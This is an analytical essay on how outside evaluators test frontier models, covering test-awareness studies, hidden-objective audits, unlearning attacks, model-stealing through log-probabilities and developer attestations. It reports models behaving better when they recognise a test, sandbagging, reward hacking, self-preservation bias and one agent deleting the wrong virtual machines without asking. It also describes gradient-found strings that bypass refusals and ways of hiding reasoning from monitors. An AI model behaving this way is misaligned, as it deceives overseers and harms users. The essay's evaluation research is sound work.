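Li and colleagues treat a model's answer to a direct question as an upper limit on what it would notice unprompted. This assumes that the model answers honestly, which nobody has tested. An average score also misses one of the more worrying possibilities, a model that misbehaves only when it is certain nobody is testing it. Such a model could do this by confidently recognising just a few real situations, even if it couldn't classify most transcripts.

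### Awareness that the model doesn't mention

Evaluators can also read the chain of thought for remarks about being in a test. AISI tried both this and direct questioning on three Claude models in simulations of work inside an AI company. Anthropic published the results in the Opus 4.6 system card.

| | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioned a test without prompting | 11.4% | 11.0% | 2.3% |
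| Recognised a single test conversation when asked | 15% | 12.5% | 45.5% |
| Picked the test from a pair of conversations when asked | 62% | 72% | 80% |

Opus 4.6 was the best of the three at recognising tests and the least likely to mention them. An evaluator who counted only the mentions would have concluded that the problem was shrinking. The 45.5% is hard to interpret without knowing how often the model mistook real conversations for tests, but the paired comparison, where guessing gives 50%, supports the same conclusion.

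The same doubt applies to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). Apollo Research, which specialises in detecting deception by AI models, found remarks about alignment testing in 16% of GPT-5.6 Sol's samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. Apollo cautioned that the lower rate might mean Sol is less aware of tests or just shows its awareness less. AISI found signs of awareness in 3.2% of Sol's samples in one evaluation and 9% in another. These rates come from different scenarios, so they can't be used to rank the models.

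Researchers with access to a model's activations can look for signs that it recognises a test without saying so. A common method compares the model's activations on test material with those on ordinary conversations. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) applies this method to six open models. The average difference between the two sets gives a direction in the model's internal space, and a probe measures how far new activations point in that direction.

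Anthropic also used an *activation oracle*, a copy of the model trained to describe activations in words. It applied the oracle to 50 random tokens from each transcript of a test in which Opus 4.6 had an opportunity to commit blackmail. It counted the model as aware if any of the 50 descriptions suggested that the model was reasoning about a test. The measured rate of awareness was very high, including in transcripts that never mentioned a test. But even a small error rate would inflate this figure. If the oracle wrongly mentioned a test for 2% of tokens, about 64% of transcripts would count as aware even if none were.

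Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) reports that Anthropic's internal methods found unspoken awareness of being tested in 6.5% of cases for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, compared with 0.8% for spoken awareness.

### Why Apollo gave no verdict on Claude Opus 4.6

Apollo received an early version of Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January. It found no serious misalignment in preliminary testing, but the model's output often included remarks that it was being tested. Apollo concluded that it couldn't learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, which would take significant time to develop, so it gave no formal assessment. In a summary written with Anthropic, Apollo said that its testing shouldn't count as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

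Apollo was right not to present these clean results as a pass. If the model recognised nearly every scenario as a test, a badly behaved version would probably have produced the same results. The shortage of time also mattered, because Apollo thought it could have learned more from further experiments.

AISI had three working days with an early version of the same model, Opus 4.6, and did report a result: it found no sabotage of AI safety research in its set of tasks. It warned that evaluation awareness complicated this finding, and that the model might sabotage research extremely rarely or wait until it was confident it wouldn't be caught. The model mentioned being tested far less often in AISI's scenarios than in Apollo's, but when asked, it could often recognise AISI's scenarios as tests. The result is therefore some evidence against frequent, careless sabotage but very little evidence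 against strategic sabotage.

### Knowing it is a test, and acting on it

A model that recognises a test might behave as it would have anyway, or it might try to do what the evaluator wants and guess wrong about what that is. In one of Apollo's sandbagging tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model was completely wrong about the test's purpose in about 70% of samples. OpenAI uses the term *metagaming* for reasoning about how graders or monitors will judge an answer, whether or not the guess is correct.

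A model can look worse in a safety test than it does in real use. Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen of OpenAI compared how often six models respected warnings in a safety test and in similar real tasks from Codex records. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), all six respected warnings less often in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models mentioned a test in 57% to 83.7% of test cases, but also in 4.6% to 23.5% of real tasks.

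Models' guesses about the test's purpose seemed to matter more than whether they recognised it as a test. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly inferred that it was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting *prompt injection* (malicious instructions planted in material that a model reads). This makes sense, because a model that mistakes a genuine warning for a planted instruction will ignore it. But the difference doesn't prove that the guesses caused the failures, since some scenarios may have been both more confusing and harder. Hsu and Arnesen also say that they could only approximately match test cases to real ones.

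A more direct check is to tell the model that it is being tested and see whether its behaviour changes. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) took a task designed to tempt models into cheating and added one line to tell them that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's barely changed, from 57% to 53%.

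This experiment needs only black-box access, so almost any outside evaluator could run it. Peralice calls the result very tentative, and chose this line because it seemed the most revealing of several already tried. The line might also have worked as a reminder to behave well. If adding the line makes no difference, the model may behave the same in tests and real use, or it may already have recognised the test.

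In its figures for newer models, Anthropic tries to count only evaluation awareness that affects behaviour. For each transcript from its automated audits, a judge uses readings of the model's internals to score awareness from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the readings connect awareness to a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Claude Mythos 5.2's transcripts reached 6, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. Cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether these choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much. Without such an estimate, a reader can't use the 43% to correct the audit's results.

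### Suppressing awareness

Researchers can also try to remove a model's awareness of being tested and run the test again. Apollo and OpenAI tried this with OpenAI's o3 by editing its chain of thought. The rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when they removed reasoning about being in a test, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such reasoning. The starting rates differ, presumably because the edits covered different sets of samples. The results suggest that o3 behaved better when it recognised a test, though inserting the reasoning did not eliminate the misbehaviour.

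Editing the written reasoning doesn't affect awareness that the model never writes down. Since Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic has intervened in the model's activations instead. For Opus 4.6, it recorded activations on pairs of prompts, such as one saying the assistant was being tested and one saying it was having a conversation. It subtracted one set of activations from the other to get a direction, then weakened that direction while the model worked. As a control, it did the same with pairs unrelated to testing, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving one.

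Anthropic tried four of these directions on several kinds of test.

| Test | Effect of suppressing awareness |
|---|---|
| Automated audits of behaviour | Moderate rise in misbehaviour with one direction; much smaller effects with the other three |
| Blackmail, framing someone for a crime, sabotaging research | Misbehaviour stayed near zero |
| Helping to deceive users, flattery | Stayed near zero |
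| Practical biology knowledge | No significant change |

In the audits, the strongest direction raised misbehaviour above the normal rates of Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, but not above Sonnet 4.5's. Most of the increase came from cooperating with users or system prompts that asked for something harmful. Self-preservation and unprompted deception rose less. The biology scores did not change, which fits the idea that awareness of being tested distorts tests of behaviour more than tests of knowledge, although Anthropic tried only two biology tasks.

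Anthropic offers two explanations for the audit results. Opus 4.6 may be more willing to help with misuse when people actually use it than in ordinary tests. Alternatively, suspecting a test may be part of how the model recognises a harmful request, in which case it would be just as suspicious when a real user made one. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, because weakening the direction would increase misuse in both cases.

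The near-zero rate of blackmail does not rule out good behaviour that occurs only in tests, because the model could still have recognised the blackmail scenario as a test. Suppression almost eliminated its remarks about being tested, but the activation oracle still detected fairly high rates of unspoken awareness.

Experiments on open models have also produced mixed results. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), suppressing test awareness in a 49-billion-parameter Nemotron model hardly changed how often it showed a bias towards its own survival. The model had mentioned a test in only 0.8% of its original answers, so there may have been little awareness to suppress. Strengthening awareness reduced the rate of bias from 56.7% to 39.9%. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), steering a small Llama model along a direction linked to test awareness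 changed its behaviour on three tasks, while steering along random directions reproduced none of the effects. The steering also made the model slightly worse at reasoning, so the changes in behaviour could partly reflect damage to the model.

An outside evaluator with ordinary black-box access can't edit a model's reasoning or steer the model. Editing requires permission to change the chain of thought partway through, and steering requires access to activations or to a version of the model that the developer has already set up for steering. Apollo Research asks developers to give outsiders the same steering tools that their own teams use. Apollo would benefit from more access, but its request is reasonable because an outsider without these tools can't repeat the developer's most relevant check.

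### More realistic tests

Evaluators can make their scenarios harder to recognise as tests without access to the model's internals, but they need to know what real use looks like. For work inside a company, they usually need the developer to provide that information. OpenAI says that stronger models more easily notice inconsistent tool responses, synthetic data and obstacles that seem designed to provoke a particular behaviour. A scenario that seemed real to earlier models may therefore look artificial to newer ones.

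Li and colleagues' software measures how often a model identifies a given test as one, so an evaluator can check this before relying on the test. It only needs to query the model. A low rate is encouraging but doesn't prove that the model didn't recognise the test, because it might not answer honestly. Building realistic scenarios also takes time, which Apollo didn't have with Opus 4.6.

### Replaying real conversations

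Deployment simulation uses past conversations instead of invented scenarios. OpenAI takes conversations with an older model, removes the last reply and has the new model write its own. For GPT-5.6 Sol, a monitor found very little metagaming in the chain of thought during these replays, but much more in some of the artificial tests.

To check the method's accuracy, OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5's conversations with GPT-5.5 itself and compared the results with what had happened. For misaligned behaviour in ChatGPT, the typical estimate was off by a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 30 in 100,000 might be estimated as 20 or 45. The error could be larger for a new model, since this check used the model from the original conversations.

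Replaying an agent's work is harder because the agent's actions change files and other systems, so OpenAI has another model simulate the tools' responses. When GPT-5.6 Sol had to tell a real record from a simulated one, it picked the wrong one 42% of the time. Guessing would be wrong 50% of the time, so the replays are convincing but still distinguishable.

Earlier replies can also reveal that a conversation is a replay. Li and colleagues had models rewrite up to the last nine messages of a conversation, and the style of the original model still affected whether judges thought the conversation was real. Replays of ordinary conversations will also seldom include the rare opportunities for serious harm that many artificial tests are designed to create.

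An outside evaluator without the developer's records can replay public collections of chats, but these may differ from what the developer's customers send. To test on customers' own chats, the developer has to run the replay itself or give the evaluator access to private data. OpenAI used only ChatGPT conversations from people who had let it use their data to improve models.

### Watching real use

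Monitoring a system in real use shows how it behaves outside a test, without anyone having to build a realistic imitation. OpenAI monitored its own staff's use of GPT-5.6 Sol and found that actions a reasonable user would strongly object to had increased by about as much as its replays predicted. In one case from real work, Sol couldn't find three virtual machines that a user had asked it to delete, so it chose three others without asking, stopped the programs running on them and removed working copies of code. This may have destroyed unsaved work on one of them.

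Monitoring may catch a problem only after it has caused harm. Monitoring how staff use a model before release confines any harm to the company, but staff use it differently from customers. The monitor also has to detect the misbehaviour, and OpenAI's monitor relies heavily on the chain of thought. A model that could recognise monitoring and hide its reasoning would defeat it.

OpenAI also gives AI agents large amounts of computing power to search for failures. According to РБК-Украина's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* (2026), the company considers fixed tests, observation and this search stronger together than any one alone. Like red-teaming, the search doesn't show how common a behaviour is.

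Outside evaluators depend on the developer even more for observations of real use than for replays, because they need to know both what happened and how thoroughly the developer looked. Hsu and Arnesen could compare test results with real behaviour because they had access to Codex records. An outside evaluator could ask the developer to make the same comparison for their own test, and to report how it matched the cases and how often the model mentioned a test, both in the test and in real use.

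## What does deeper access add, and what does it cost?

In the sandbagging game, fine-tuning exposed a model that prompting had not. Anthropic intervened in Claude Opus 4.6's activations to see how it behaved when it was less aware of being tested. An evaluator who can only send queries can't do either, and researchers disagree about how much that matters.

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access isn't enough for a rigorous audit. One reason is that queries can reveal a fault but can't rule one out, which studying the model's internals might do. Suppose an evaluator worries that a model tells users what they want to hear about politics. Using only queries, the evaluator can compare the answers that conservative and liberal users get, but might miss a question on which they differ. With access to the model's activations, the evaluator can train classifiers to predict the user's politics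 from them. If no classifier succeeds, that is better evidence that the model isn't tailoring its answers. This result will probably be rare, since a capable model's activations are likely to encode a user's politics whether or not the model panders to them.

Gradients also make it easier to search for failures. Researchers have used the gradients of open models to compute strings that look like gibberish but get round a model's refusals, and some of these strings also worked on GPT-4 and Claude 2. A person writing prompts by hand would almost never have found them. But outsiders can do some white-box work on an open model and then try the result on a closed one, as these researchers did.

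Queries are also a poor way to find the cause of a failure. Asking a model to explain a bad answer doesn't help much, because its explanation often doesn't match the reasoning that produced the answer. A developer who knows only which prompts fail may train the model on those prompts and leave the underlying fault in place.

Cen and Alur consider black-box access the minimum for a meaningful audit, because it lets an auditor test the finished system. They compare it to crash-testing a car, and they compare access to the weights to crash-testing the car and also inspecting every component. A black-box test also works on any model that takes the same kind of input, so an auditor can use one test on many companies' models and needn't rewrite it when a company changes its model's architecture.

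One of their examples shows what such a test can miss. Around 2017, Facebook began counting an emoji reaction five times as much as a like when it ranked posts. Its data scientists found that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, but the public learned this only in 2021, from a whistleblower. An auditor who had seen the formula could have asked about it years earlier, but couldn't have learned from the formula alone what users were seeing.

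The two papers agree more than they first appear to. Cen and Alur accept that black-box tests can't reveal a developer's intentions or whether it followed good practice, and that auditors often need more access. They mainly object to routine full access to the whole training process, because auditors can't tailor a large-scale audit to every system. But they write that the results of black-box audits are guaranteed to reflect how a system behaves in practice. That is no longer a safe assumption, because a provider or a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently.

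### A hidden objective

The most direct way to find out what deeper access adds is to hide something in a model and see who can find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) summarises an auditing game that Marks and colleagues described in 2025. The model had a hidden objective of *reward hacking*, which means getting high marks from whatever grades its answers in ways its designers didn't intend. Marks and colleagues had also trained it to conceal the objective. Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three found the objective.

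Two techniques from that work don't need the weights. The evaluator can have the model write the user's next message instead of the assistant's reply, or remove the chat format and have the model continue raw text. A model that has learned to keep a secret in its replies as an assistant may reveal it in these other kinds of text.

Three of the four teams succeeded, a much better result than the sandbagging team achieved before it could fine-tune. But four teams and one hidden objective are far too few to compare kinds of access, and people who have learned the objective can't repeat the exercise.

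### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent, which they can run as often as they like. They trained versions of Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours. One version flatters every user. Another gives researchers from Anthropic only positive feedback, and another subtly favours Russia's interests when it discusses policy.

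The researchers implanted each behaviour in some models by training them on chat transcripts that demonstrated it, and in others by training them on 40,000 invented documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess, either by showing them examples of discreet answers or, in a stronger method, by also penalising confessions. Combining the 14 behaviours with the two ways of implanting them and the two ways of concealing them produced 56 models.

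The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the model under investigation, and in most runs it also had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and another model judged whether any was right. It investigated each model 16 times with each tool.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None, only ordinary chat | 35.5% |
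| Continuing raw text, with a batch of generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's message, with a batch of generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Forcing the first words of the model's answer, with a batch of generated prompts | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without generated prompts | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

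The three best tools were all black-box, and in each one a second model wrote and ran a varied batch of prompts. However, an ordinary chat service doesn't let users remove the chat format or write the start of the model's answer. An outside evaluator would have to ask for permission to do these things, although this access reveals much less about the model than access to its activations would.

The five white-box tools read or altered the model's activations. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that had learned from documents and had the milder concealment training, but lowered it by three to four percentage points on models with the stronger concealment training. No tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points on the hardest group, the models that had learned from transcripts and had the stronger training.

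The 58.0% for raw text also depends heavily on how the models learned their behaviour. The tool succeeded more than 80% of the time on models trained on documents, so it succeeded only about 31% of the time on the others. The gap makes sense, because a model trained on thousands of documents about its own behaviour may well reproduce them when it continues a text. A company's model is unlikely to have picked up a fault from such documents.

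### Why good tools didn't always help

Some tools produced useful evidence when the researchers tested them separately but didn't improve the agent's results. Often the agent didn't use them. In two thirds of the runs in which it could have continued raw text, it never did. When it could force the first words of an answer, it often chose words the model would probably have written anyway.

Other tools misdirected the agent. Models steered towards honesty often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent spent its time investigating those. When given Petri's transcripts, the agent asked the model about a third as many questions of its own and missed behaviours it would normally have found.

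The agent also misread good evidence. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that returns the expected test answers. A *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks activations down into features that people can label, pointed to competitive programming formats. That was close to the answer, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and never tried an impossible problem. Another model's hidden behaviour was to become more and more enthusiastic during a conversation. Petri's summaries described this, but the agent mistook it for flattery.

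White-box tools did make a large difference in some cases. One model was sceptical of AI regulation only when it discussed specific laws. With ordinary chat, the agent discovered this in one run out of 16. It succeeded in eight runs with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with an activation oracle, which describes activations in words. But it succeeded in 15 with each of two black-box tools that used generated prompts. For the model that favours Anthropic's researchers, none of the white-box tools helped. When the agent had that model write users' messages, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent found the behaviour in 15 runs out of 16.

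These results suggest that access to a model's activations isn't enough to find its hidden behaviours. Evaluators also need time to make the tools usable. Sheshadri and colleagues had to filter the output of the sparse autoencoder and the activation oracle in several stages, which they developed on models whose behaviours they already knew. An evaluator with four days and an unfamiliar model can't do that. A more capable agent, or an experienced person, might use the same tools better. AuditBench also didn't test whether fine-tuning or searching the training data would help.

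### Changing the weights

The evidence for fine-tuning is better. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) studied *unlearning*, which is training meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. They applied eight unlearning methods to a Llama 3 model with eight billion parameters, then tried to restore the knowledge with five kinds of attack that change only the prompt and six that tamper with the weights or activations. They measured the knowledge with multiple-choice questions about biology that could help someone do harm, on which guessing would score about 25%.

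| Model | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Random misdirection | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| Tamper attack resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% |

An evaluator who could only write prompts would probably conclude that representation rerouting had removed the knowledge, since the model still did little better than guessing under the best prompt attack. Tampering brought the score back to 66%. The fine-tuning attacks used at most 16 training steps and 128 examples. For six of the eight methods, a single step raised the score by over 25 points. The one method that mostly withstood fine-tuning, tamper attack resistance, had left the model barely able to write fluently.

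The attackers fine-tuned some of the models on only 128 examples from biology papers, and the scores rose to about the level of the original model and no further. This is much stronger evidence that the models recovered old knowledge than that they learned new facts.

Che and colleagues also tested whether evaluators can use tampering to anticipate prompt attacks that nobody has invented yet. They tried two kinds of fine-tuning on each of 65 models, including versions from earlier stages of each unlearning method. On 64 of them, the more successful kind raised the score at least as much as the best prompt attack did. AISI then contributed a prompt attack that it kept secret from the researchers defending the models. Fine-tuning did at least as well as that attack on 60 of the 65 models.

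An evaluator can therefore treat the score after fine-tuning as a cautious estimate of what clever prompting might achieve. It can be much too cautious, as the difference between 28% and 66% shows. Customers who can reach a model only through prompts may never get near 66%. The higher figure is more relevant for a model that people can download or fine-tune, or that someone might steal. Tampering added less to precise prediction of the worst prompt attack. With four attacks as predictors, the correlation between predicted and actual results rose from 0.77 to 0.83 when some of the four were tampering attacks.

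The unlearning results all come from one small model. In a parallel test on nine models trained to refuse harmful requests, fine-tuning again tended to beat prompting, but the sample was too small to show a reliable correlation. *TamperBench* (2026) offers a shared set of tampering attacks and scoring methods, which should make it easier to repeat such tests on other models.

### What planted behaviours can't show

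The researchers in the auditing games knew the right answers because they had planted the behaviours themselves. They needed that knowledge to score the investigators, but this setup also makes the games easier than a real audit in several ways.

Every AuditBench model had a planted behaviour, and the agent knew it was looking for one, so the benchmark can't measure false alarms. The agent would have produced ten guesses even about an ordinary model, and a developer or regulator that receives ten suspicions about every model will soon stop acting on them. The sandbagging game did include three honest models, and the human team wrongly suspected all of them at first.

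The researchers also planted the behaviours with short, narrow training. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that such training changes a small and readable part of a model's internals. A fault that develops gradually over all of training may be spread more thinly, so white-box tools might do worse on real faults than they did here. But real faults may be easier to find than behaviours that researchers deliberately trained a model to conceal. We can't tell from the games which effect is larger. The games do allow a fair comparison between tools on the same models, but even the ranking of the tools changed with the training method.

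The unlearning experiments have this problem to a lesser degree. The biology knowledge came from the model's ordinary training, and only the attempt to suppress it was artificial. Developers do try to suppress dangerous knowledge, so an outside evaluator might face a similar case.

### Apollo Research's case for white-box access

In May 2026, Apollo Research and the AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute argued that outside evaluators now need white-box access to assess the risk of losing control of an AI system. They expect more capable models to be better at hiding evaluation awareness, so Apollo concludes that evaluators must assume it is always present and materially affects every black-box result.

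That claim is too broad for evaluations in general, since suppressing Opus 4.6's awareness did not significantly change its practical biology scores. It is much more reasonable for tests of deception.

Apollo asks for the raw chain of thought, fine-tuning, versions of the model with fewer safeguards, all relevant tools and the activations. Of these, fine-tuning has the strongest experimental support. The case for activations depends partly on Apollo's claim that training can't suppress signals in activations as easily as it can change what a model writes. Apollo mentions one encouraging result, in which Anthropic put a model's activations into words and found signs of awareness 16% of the time, though the model had never mentioned it. But in AuditBench, white-box tools became less useful when the models had stronger training against confessing. The agent may have been the cause, but the result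 is still a reason not to take Apollo's claim for granted.

Apollo also proposes *access parity*, under which outsiders would get access equivalent to whatever the company's own evaluators relied on, unless the company can show that outsiders don't need it. Outsiders would need that access just to repeat the company's checks, so the proposal doesn't depend on white-box tools being better at finding faults. But parity gives outsiders no extra access for methods the company hasn't used, and it might discourage the company from trying them.

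### How log-probabilities reveal a model's size

Even modest access can reveal trade secrets. Log-probabilities let evaluators use far fewer queries, but *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) showed that anyone who receives enough log-probabilities can work out part of a model's design.

A language model turns the text it has read into a list of numbers called the hidden state, h. The length of this list, H, is the model's *hidden dimension*, and it is a rough guide to the model's overall size. To choose the next token, the model multiplies h by a fixed table of weights, W, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives one raw score, or logit, per token:

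ℓ = W h

The vocabulary may contain 100,000 tokens, so ℓ is a very long list. But the model calculates all of it from only H numbers, perhaps a few thousand. An attacker can send N different prompts and put the resulting lists side by side in a matrix:

L = W × [h₁ h₂ … h_N]

The *rank* of a matrix is the largest number of columns you can choose so that none is a linear combination of the others. The rank of L can't be higher than H, however many prompts the attacker sends, and it will normally equal H if the prompts are varied and N is larger than H.

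In a toy model with a vocabulary of three tokens, three prompts produce the lists (1, 2, 3), (3, 1, 4) and (5, 5, 10). The third list is the second plus twice the first, so it adds nothing new. If every further list is also a combination of the first two, the hidden dimension is 2. With a real model, the attacker keeps collecting lists until new ones stop adding anything. If this happens after 4,096 lists, the hidden dimension is 4,096. Because of rounding errors, each new list always adds a little, so in practice the attacker looks for a sharp drop in the amount added.

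Log-probabilities are logits minus a constant that differs for each prompt and makes the probabilities add up to one. The attacker can remove this constant by subtracting the first token's log-probability from all the others, and then count as before.

The paper also includes a method for recovering W, but the attacker can't learn it exactly from the outputs, because replacing W with WA⁻¹ and h with Ah gives the same scores for any invertible matrix A. W is also only the last of the model's many layers, so the attacker doesn't get a working copy of the model.

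This simple version of the attack needs a score for every token in the vocabulary. Returning only the top few scores makes the attack harder, though the paper later relaxes this requirement. *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026) proposes adding small changes to the logits so that the attacker gets the wrong rank. A developer that did this for an outside evaluator would have to make sure the changes didn't also distort the very small probabilities the evaluator wants to measure.

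### How risky is each kind of access?

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) tries to compare the security risks systematically. The authors wrote it for RUSI, a British defence think tank, with support from Google and after consulting 39 experts. Their matrix rates how much each type of access to a closed model contributes to each type of threat. "High" means an attack would be significantly harder without that access, and "low" means the access contributes only indirectly or a little. The table below gives some of their ratings.

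| Access | Theft of the model | Rebuilding it from know-how | Tampering | Bypassing safeguards | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries and outputs | Medium | Low | None given | High | Low |
| Reading internals | High | Medium | None given | Medium | High |
| Changing internals | Medium | None given | High | High | Medium |
| Training data | None given | High | Medium | Low | High |
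| Evaluation data and results | None given | Medium | Low | Medium | High |

Hurel and colleagues include logits in the type of access called "queries and outputs", which they think helps little in rebuilding a model. They rate the ability to change a model's internals as the riskiest type of access, because someone could use it to insert a backdoor or remove safeguards. This type includes fine-tuning, the form of deeper access with the best evidence behind it. The danger is easier to manage if the evaluator fine-tunes a separate copy that the developer deletes afterwards, since customers then never use the altered model.

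The matrix doesn't show how much risk an outside evaluator would add. Queries get a "high" for bypassing safeguards, but a company that sells its model already lets millions of customers send queries. An evaluator's queries add little risk unless the evaluator has a version without safeguards. Similarly, Casper and colleagues think employees may be more likely than auditors to take know-how to a competitor, because AI companies regularly try to recruit each other's researchers.

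Hurel and colleagues call their ratings indicative and say some of the threats are hypothetical. Their real examples don't necessarily involve evaluators. The closest example is from 2023, when Meta sent its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers and the full weights ended up on a public file-sharing network. That is a good argument against sending out copies of the weights, but evaluators can do most white-box work without having a copy.

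### Ways to share a model safely

One option is a controlled interface. The evaluator sends instructions for an analysis and the developer's servers run it, so the weights stay with the developer. Fine-tuning services already work this way. Casper and colleagues also describe a proposal in which evaluators develop their tests with full access to a mock version of the model and its data, and the developer then runs the tests on the real one. This should work well for a test that the evaluator can plan in advance, but less well for an open-ended investigation in which each step depends on the previous result.

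An evaluator can sometimes recover weights that never leave the server. If the evaluator can see the hidden states as well as the logits, ℓ = W h gives linear equations in W, and H independent hidden states are enough to solve for W exactly. Access to activations at other layers might reveal more. An interface could return only the result of an analysis, such as a probe's score, but then the evaluator couldn't look through the activations for something unexpected. Casper and colleagues say that designing a comprehensive, flexible and secure interface is still an open research problem. They suggest letting a developer object to a particular request and having someone else decide.

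Hurel and colleagues recommend further controls, including hardware security keys, accounts that expire automatically, and logs of what evaluators do. Logging could conflict with the EU Code's limits on storing evaluators' test inputs and outputs. A log of who connected and when would conflict less with those limits than a log of every prompt, but would be less useful for spotting attempts to copy the model.

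Secure enclaves (trusted execution environments) could in principle protect both a developer's weights and an evaluator's test questions. Each side would put in its own material and see only the agreed results. Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that such tools would probably have to become more efficient for large computations, and easier to operate, before developers could rely on them at scale. For example, enclaves still required everyone involved to be online at the same time.

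Evaluators can also work at the developer's offices, on machines they can't copy anything from. This gives them the most freedom, because they can run any analysis they think of without waiting for someone to add it to an interface. Casper and colleagues compare it to nuclear inspection, for which the International Atomic Energy Agency employs over 300 inspectors from about 80 countries. Financial auditors handle confidential information under contracts and professional rules that regulators enforce.

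On-site work is expensive, and few evaluators could send staff to several companies at once. It also depends on confidentiality, and Casper and colleagues doubt that, without legal backing, AI companies could hold visiting auditors to confidentiality rules as effectively as they hold their own employees. The six METR staff at Anthropic work under a voluntary arrangement between the two organisations, so their experience may show whether contracts alone are enough.

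## What can be done with evidence that only the developer can supply?

An evaluator who can read every weight in a model still can't see how the developer trained it, what the developer's own testers found, or whether the developer's engineers have a tool that makes the model perform much better. The evaluator has to ask the developer, and the answer is an *attestation*, a statement of fact that the evaluator relies on and cannot fully check.

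Besides accepting or rejecting a developer's attestation, an evaluator can work out which conclusions depend on it, ask for the evidence behind it, interview employees who should know, and tell readers where it relied on the company's word. METR has published enough about its dealings with OpenAI and Anthropic to show how much each step can achieve.

### The checklist for GPT-5

METR introduced its "assurance checklist" when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025. METR measured the model's performance on software tasks and used AI to review its reasoning. The review found many cases of cheating and helped METR judge that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. But if OpenAI had trained the model to keep certain thoughts out of its reasoning, the review would have missed them, and the test scores could have been too low without anyone noticing. According to METR's *Progress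 Report June-August 2025* (2025), OpenAI's answers to the checklist made METR more confident that neither the scores nor the review was misleading.

METR concluded that GPT-5 and modest improvements on it were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating AI research or by running and copying themselves outside human control. Readers couldn't see exactly what OpenAI had said in support of this conclusion. Lucas Sato of METR wrote in an online comment that METR had removed some details and specific wording of the checklist, along with some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, but that none of the removals affected METR's conclusions.

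In November 2025 METR did the same for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a later OpenAI model, and this time it published a summary of OpenAI's assertions next to the assumption each one supported. The first two columns below come from that summary. The third follows from how METR used each assumption.

| METR's assumption | What OpenAI asserted | What follows if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Training gave the model no reason to hide relevant information | OpenAI had not artificially suppressed relevant abilities or directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning | Low scores and innocent-looking reasoning could both be products of the training |
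| The model is not much better than earlier ones at sandbagging or tampering | The measured abilities fit the increase in training computation; OpenAI knew no particular reason why the reasoning would be harder to monitor than METR assumed | A search of the reasoning for deliberate failure could miss it |
| METR's results agree with what OpenAI's researchers know | OpenAI knew of nothing that directly contradicts the core results, and had shared any tool or technique known to improve performance drastically | The true time horizon could be much longer than the measured one |
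| The model has no unexpectedly easy way to sabotage safety or security at OpenAI | OpenAI did not rely on the model for critical safety work, and kept some human oversight of any security-critical work | A model with modest abilities could do serious damage |
| The assumptions behind METR's six-month forecast are reasonable | OpenAI shared confidential information about them | Models could become dangerous sooner than METR forecast |

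METR states that it didn't verify any of this and assumed it was true. It could test a few points indirectly. For example, it ran the model in OpenAI's Codex software and got a time horizon of less than an hour, compared with 2 hours 42 minutes in its own software. The two runs used somewhat different tasks, but METR at least wasn't missing much better scores by not using Codex. METR also searched the model's reasoning for signs of sandbagging and found none. That search is a weaker check on OpenAI, because it only works if what OpenAI said about training is true.

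The forecast is the hardest part to check. METR extrapolated from past growth and got a worst-case time horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. It thought that most reasonable versions of the calculation stayed below 20 hours, too short for either kind of catastrophe. Both estimates assumed that OpenAI wasn't about to make an algorithmic breakthrough or an unusually large increase in computing power, and OpenAI was much better placed than METR to know whether that was true. A reader learns only that OpenAI told METR something relevant. Later results don't settle whether the forecast was right, because GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon in June 2026 depended heavily on how METR treated cheating.

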